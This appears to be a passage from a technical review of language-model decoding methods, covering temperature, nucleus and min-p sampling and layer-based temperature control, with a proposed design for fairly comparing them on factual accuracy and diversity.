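How much a higher temperature reduces factual accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *MemoReason* (2026), the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on factual questions barely fell, from 69.7% at temperature 0 to 69.4% at 0.5. When He and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.6 to 1.0 on TriviaQA, both errors and the number of distinct correct answers increased. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of molecules were less factually consistent at a temperature of 0.9 than at 0.1.

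Factual consistency can fall much more in summaries. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compares greedy decoding with random sampling, using an automatic score for how well the source supports a summary. On short news summaries, random sampling lowered the score from 58.9 to 19.2 for BART, an older model, and from 83.6 to 67.3 for a Llama model.

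Raising the temperature doesn't always produce more useful variety. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) measures precision, roughly the share of outputs that resemble good reference texts, and recall, the share of the reference texts' range that the outputs cover. Lower temperatures generally raised precision and reduced recall. In story writing and programming, however, higher temperatures did little for recall at first and eventually reduced it, so raising the temperature too far can make both measures worse. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that temperature appreciably changed how similar the stories were in only one of the models it tested.

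### Nucleus sampling and its variants

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argued that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't yet be false, but the next few words can make it so. Their factual nucleus sampling therefore lowers p as each sentence goes on:

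p_t = max( ω, p · λ^(t−1) )

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets the rate of decline, and ω is the lowest value allowed. With p and λ both at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the value falls from 0.90 at the first token to 0.59 at the fifth, and reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.90 at the start of the next sentence.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that continued sentences about topics covered in Wikipedia. They measured error as the share of names, dates and other named entities missing from the relevant article, and diversity as the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations.

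| Method | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

These four points alone don't show a better trade-off, because lowering p in ordinary nucleus sampling would also reduce both errors and variety. Lee and colleagues therefore ran ordinary sampling at six values of p from 0.9 down to 0.3, and the factual version made fewer errors than it did at every matching level of diversity. The error measure is rough, because it counts a true statement about someone the article doesn't mention as an error, but it correlated at −0.77 with an expert's judgement of factual accuracy.

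Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, also compared methods at equal diversity. They trained a small model to estimate how much of the main model's uncertainty an infinitely large model would not share, and reduced p when this excess was high. In the default form of their rule, with its control parameter at 1, p is 1 when there is no excess and about 0.61 when the excess is 0.5 nats. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, they report better factual accuracy than existing samplers at the same diversity. Neither method uses information from earlier layers, so a method can beat a fixed p or temperature without it.

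### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p and reported that it gave better quality and diversity than nucleus sampling, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. The original human study had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with nucleus sampling and plain temperature sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Only one of the 12 comparisons still favoured min-p after they corrected for multiple tests. In a second human study by min-p's developers, min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did at other settings.

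Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, before and after post-training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They compared the best score each method reached after trying the same number of settings. Using the same number matters because the best of 60 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of six, even if the methods are equally good. With equal tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. With a different prompt format, it scored higher for two of 12 models.

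That sweep measured only accuracy, so it couldn't rule out a better trade-off with diversity. In *Control the Temperature* (2025), Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 25 answers per problem and counted variety only among the correct ones. As temperature changed, min-p, nucleus sampling and three other methods usually followed the same trade-off curve, and none was clearly best. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), no min-p threshold at temperature 1.6 gave a higher pass@1 than the best threshold at temperature 1.

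Some evidence supports other truncation rules. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports that its method, whose only setting is temperature, was more accurate than min-p and other samplers at the same diversity. That result comes from Llama 2 7B on one set of science questions.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, change the probabilities according to how uncertain the model will be over the next few tokens:

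q(v) ∝ p(v) · e^(−αH(v))

H(v) is the expected entropy of the text after token v. If two equally probable tokens have future entropies of 2 and 6 nats, an α of 0.2 raises the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.69. A negative α favours the less predictable continuation.

The method produced more varied stories than nucleus sampling or min-p, and its news summaries were slightly closer in meaning to the comparison text. But Ahmed and Singh measured these two qualities on different tasks and at single settings, so the results don't give a trade-off curve. On GSM8K, the method's accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding. All the accuracies they list are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that they tested only 82 problems and that the method got five more right than greedy decoding.

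### Using earlier layers to set the temperature

Earlier layers may be more useful for deciding when to take risks than for supplying tokens. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, read a distribution from every layer and calculate its average divergence K from the last layer's. K was higher for tokens that state facts than for function words, which fits what DoLa's developers found. Their Dynamic Focus Decoding then samples from the last layer at a temperature of

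T = T_0 · 2^(−K/σ)

T_0 is set so that the temperature is 1 when K equals its average. If the average is 8 and σ is 5, a token with a K of 10 gets a temperature of 0.76, and one with a K of 6 gets 1.32. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, with diversity measured as the percentage of distinct word pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 65.4% | 74.1% |
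| With Dynamic Focus Decoding | 68.6% | 75.7% |
| With DoLa | 66.7% | 66.9% |
| With both | 69.2% | 68.3% |

DoLa raised accuracy but lowered diversity, as a lower temperature might have done, so we can't tell from these figures whether it improves the trade-off. Dynamic Focus Decoding improved both, including on TruthfulQA, where the share of answers that were true and informative rose from 39.7% with plain temperature sampling to 41.6%, and diversity rose from 87.2% to 88.8%.

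Luo and colleagues tuned σ but kept the baselines at temperature 1 in their main tests. That would usually make the comparison unfair, but it matters less here because both accuracy and diversity improved. If raising the temperature increases diversity but lowers accuracy, no single baseline temperature could match both results. However, the gains were small, and the StrategyQA test had only 500 questions. The diversity measure also counts wrong answers, so some of the added diversity could come from a wider range of errors.

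The comparison also does not show that the earlier layers are necessary, because none of the four baselines sets the temperature from the last layer's own entropy, which would be simpler. Some evidence suggests that the choice of layers matters, though. When Luo and colleagues calculated K from only the lower half of the network, accuracy was 67.7% and diversity 72.5%, compared with 65.8% and 75.5% when they used only the upper half.

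Troshin and colleagues also use internal states to decide when to sample. They define the risk of sampling at a given point as

risk = R(greedy token) − average R(sampled token)

where R is 1 if the answer is correct when the model continues greedily from that token, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the next token is a price, the greedy choice of 20 leads to the right answer, and sampling picks a price that leads to a wrong one 30% of the time. The risk is then 0.3. A linear classifier estimates the risk from the states at all layers, and the decoder takes the greedy token when the estimate is high.

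This selective sampling gave a better trade-off than min-p on all three maths tests. The difference was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and larger above that. This is evidence that a model's internal states can help protect the tokens an answer depends on. But the classifier also uses the last layer and learns from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the intermediate layers were responsible, or that they would be a good source of tokens.

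### How to test a layer against a tuned temperature

No published study appears to compare generating from an earlier layer, or mixing one in, with tuning the temperature while matching diversity and grading factual accuracy. The closest is a study by He and colleagues, which measured errors and diversity at each layer for temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0. Layer 4 of the 1-billion-parameter model had the best combined score at every temperature, but the full model checked each layer's drafts, and the combined score doesn't compare settings at equal diversity. Tan and colleagues tested layer mixing at several temperatures but measured only pass@n. Chang and colleagues plotted DoLa, which contrasts layers, and temperature sampling on the same axes of factual accuracy and diversity, but that comparison doesn't cover generating from an earlier layer or mixing one in.

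A fair test would use the same model and prompts for both methods. The prompts should have many correct answers, as Zhang, Wang and Soh's request to name a national park does. Prompts that call for longer answers, such as short biographies, would test whether errors build up over many tokens.

The test should include an ordinary model and a copy trained for early exit. Exit training can also change the last layer's output, so the test should compare the copy's early layers with the last layers of both versions. When tokens are generated from an earlier layer, the full model must not correct them. All methods should use the same readout, which should either apply the final normalisation or use a trained map.

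The test would then run each layer at a full range of temperatures, on its own, contrasted with the last layer, and mixed into the last layer. It would run the last layer at the same temperatures, with and without truncation. It should also keep the order of truncation and temperature fixed. In the worked example, min-p at 0.05 removes the wrong answer if applied before temperature 2 but keeps it if applied afterwards, because the temperature raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.10 and lowers the cutoff to 0.035.

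A search over 32 layers and eight temperatures tries 256 settings, while a search over temperature alone tries eight. The larger search would probably make the layer method look better by luck, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Researchers could choose the settings on half of the prompts and report results on the other half. They could also give the last layer an equally large search over temperatures and truncation rules.

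Graders who don't know which method produced an answer should mark each factual claim as true, false or impossible to check, and record refusals separately. Otherwise a method could lower its error rate by producing more refusals. The diversity score should measure differences in meaning among correct answers, using the same number of correct answers for each method so that accuracy alone doesn't raise the score.

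The settings will rarely match exactly in diversity, but a straight line between two neighbouring points on a curve gives a reasonable estimate of the errors in between. If temperature gives 8% errors at a diversity of 0.30 and 12% at 0.40, using each setting for a random half of the prompts gives about 10% at 0.35. An earlier layer with 9% errors at 0.35 would be better by one percentage point. To check that the gain came from what the layer contains, the test could also mix in random noise of the same strength, much as Zeng and colleagues did for Exploratory Sampling.
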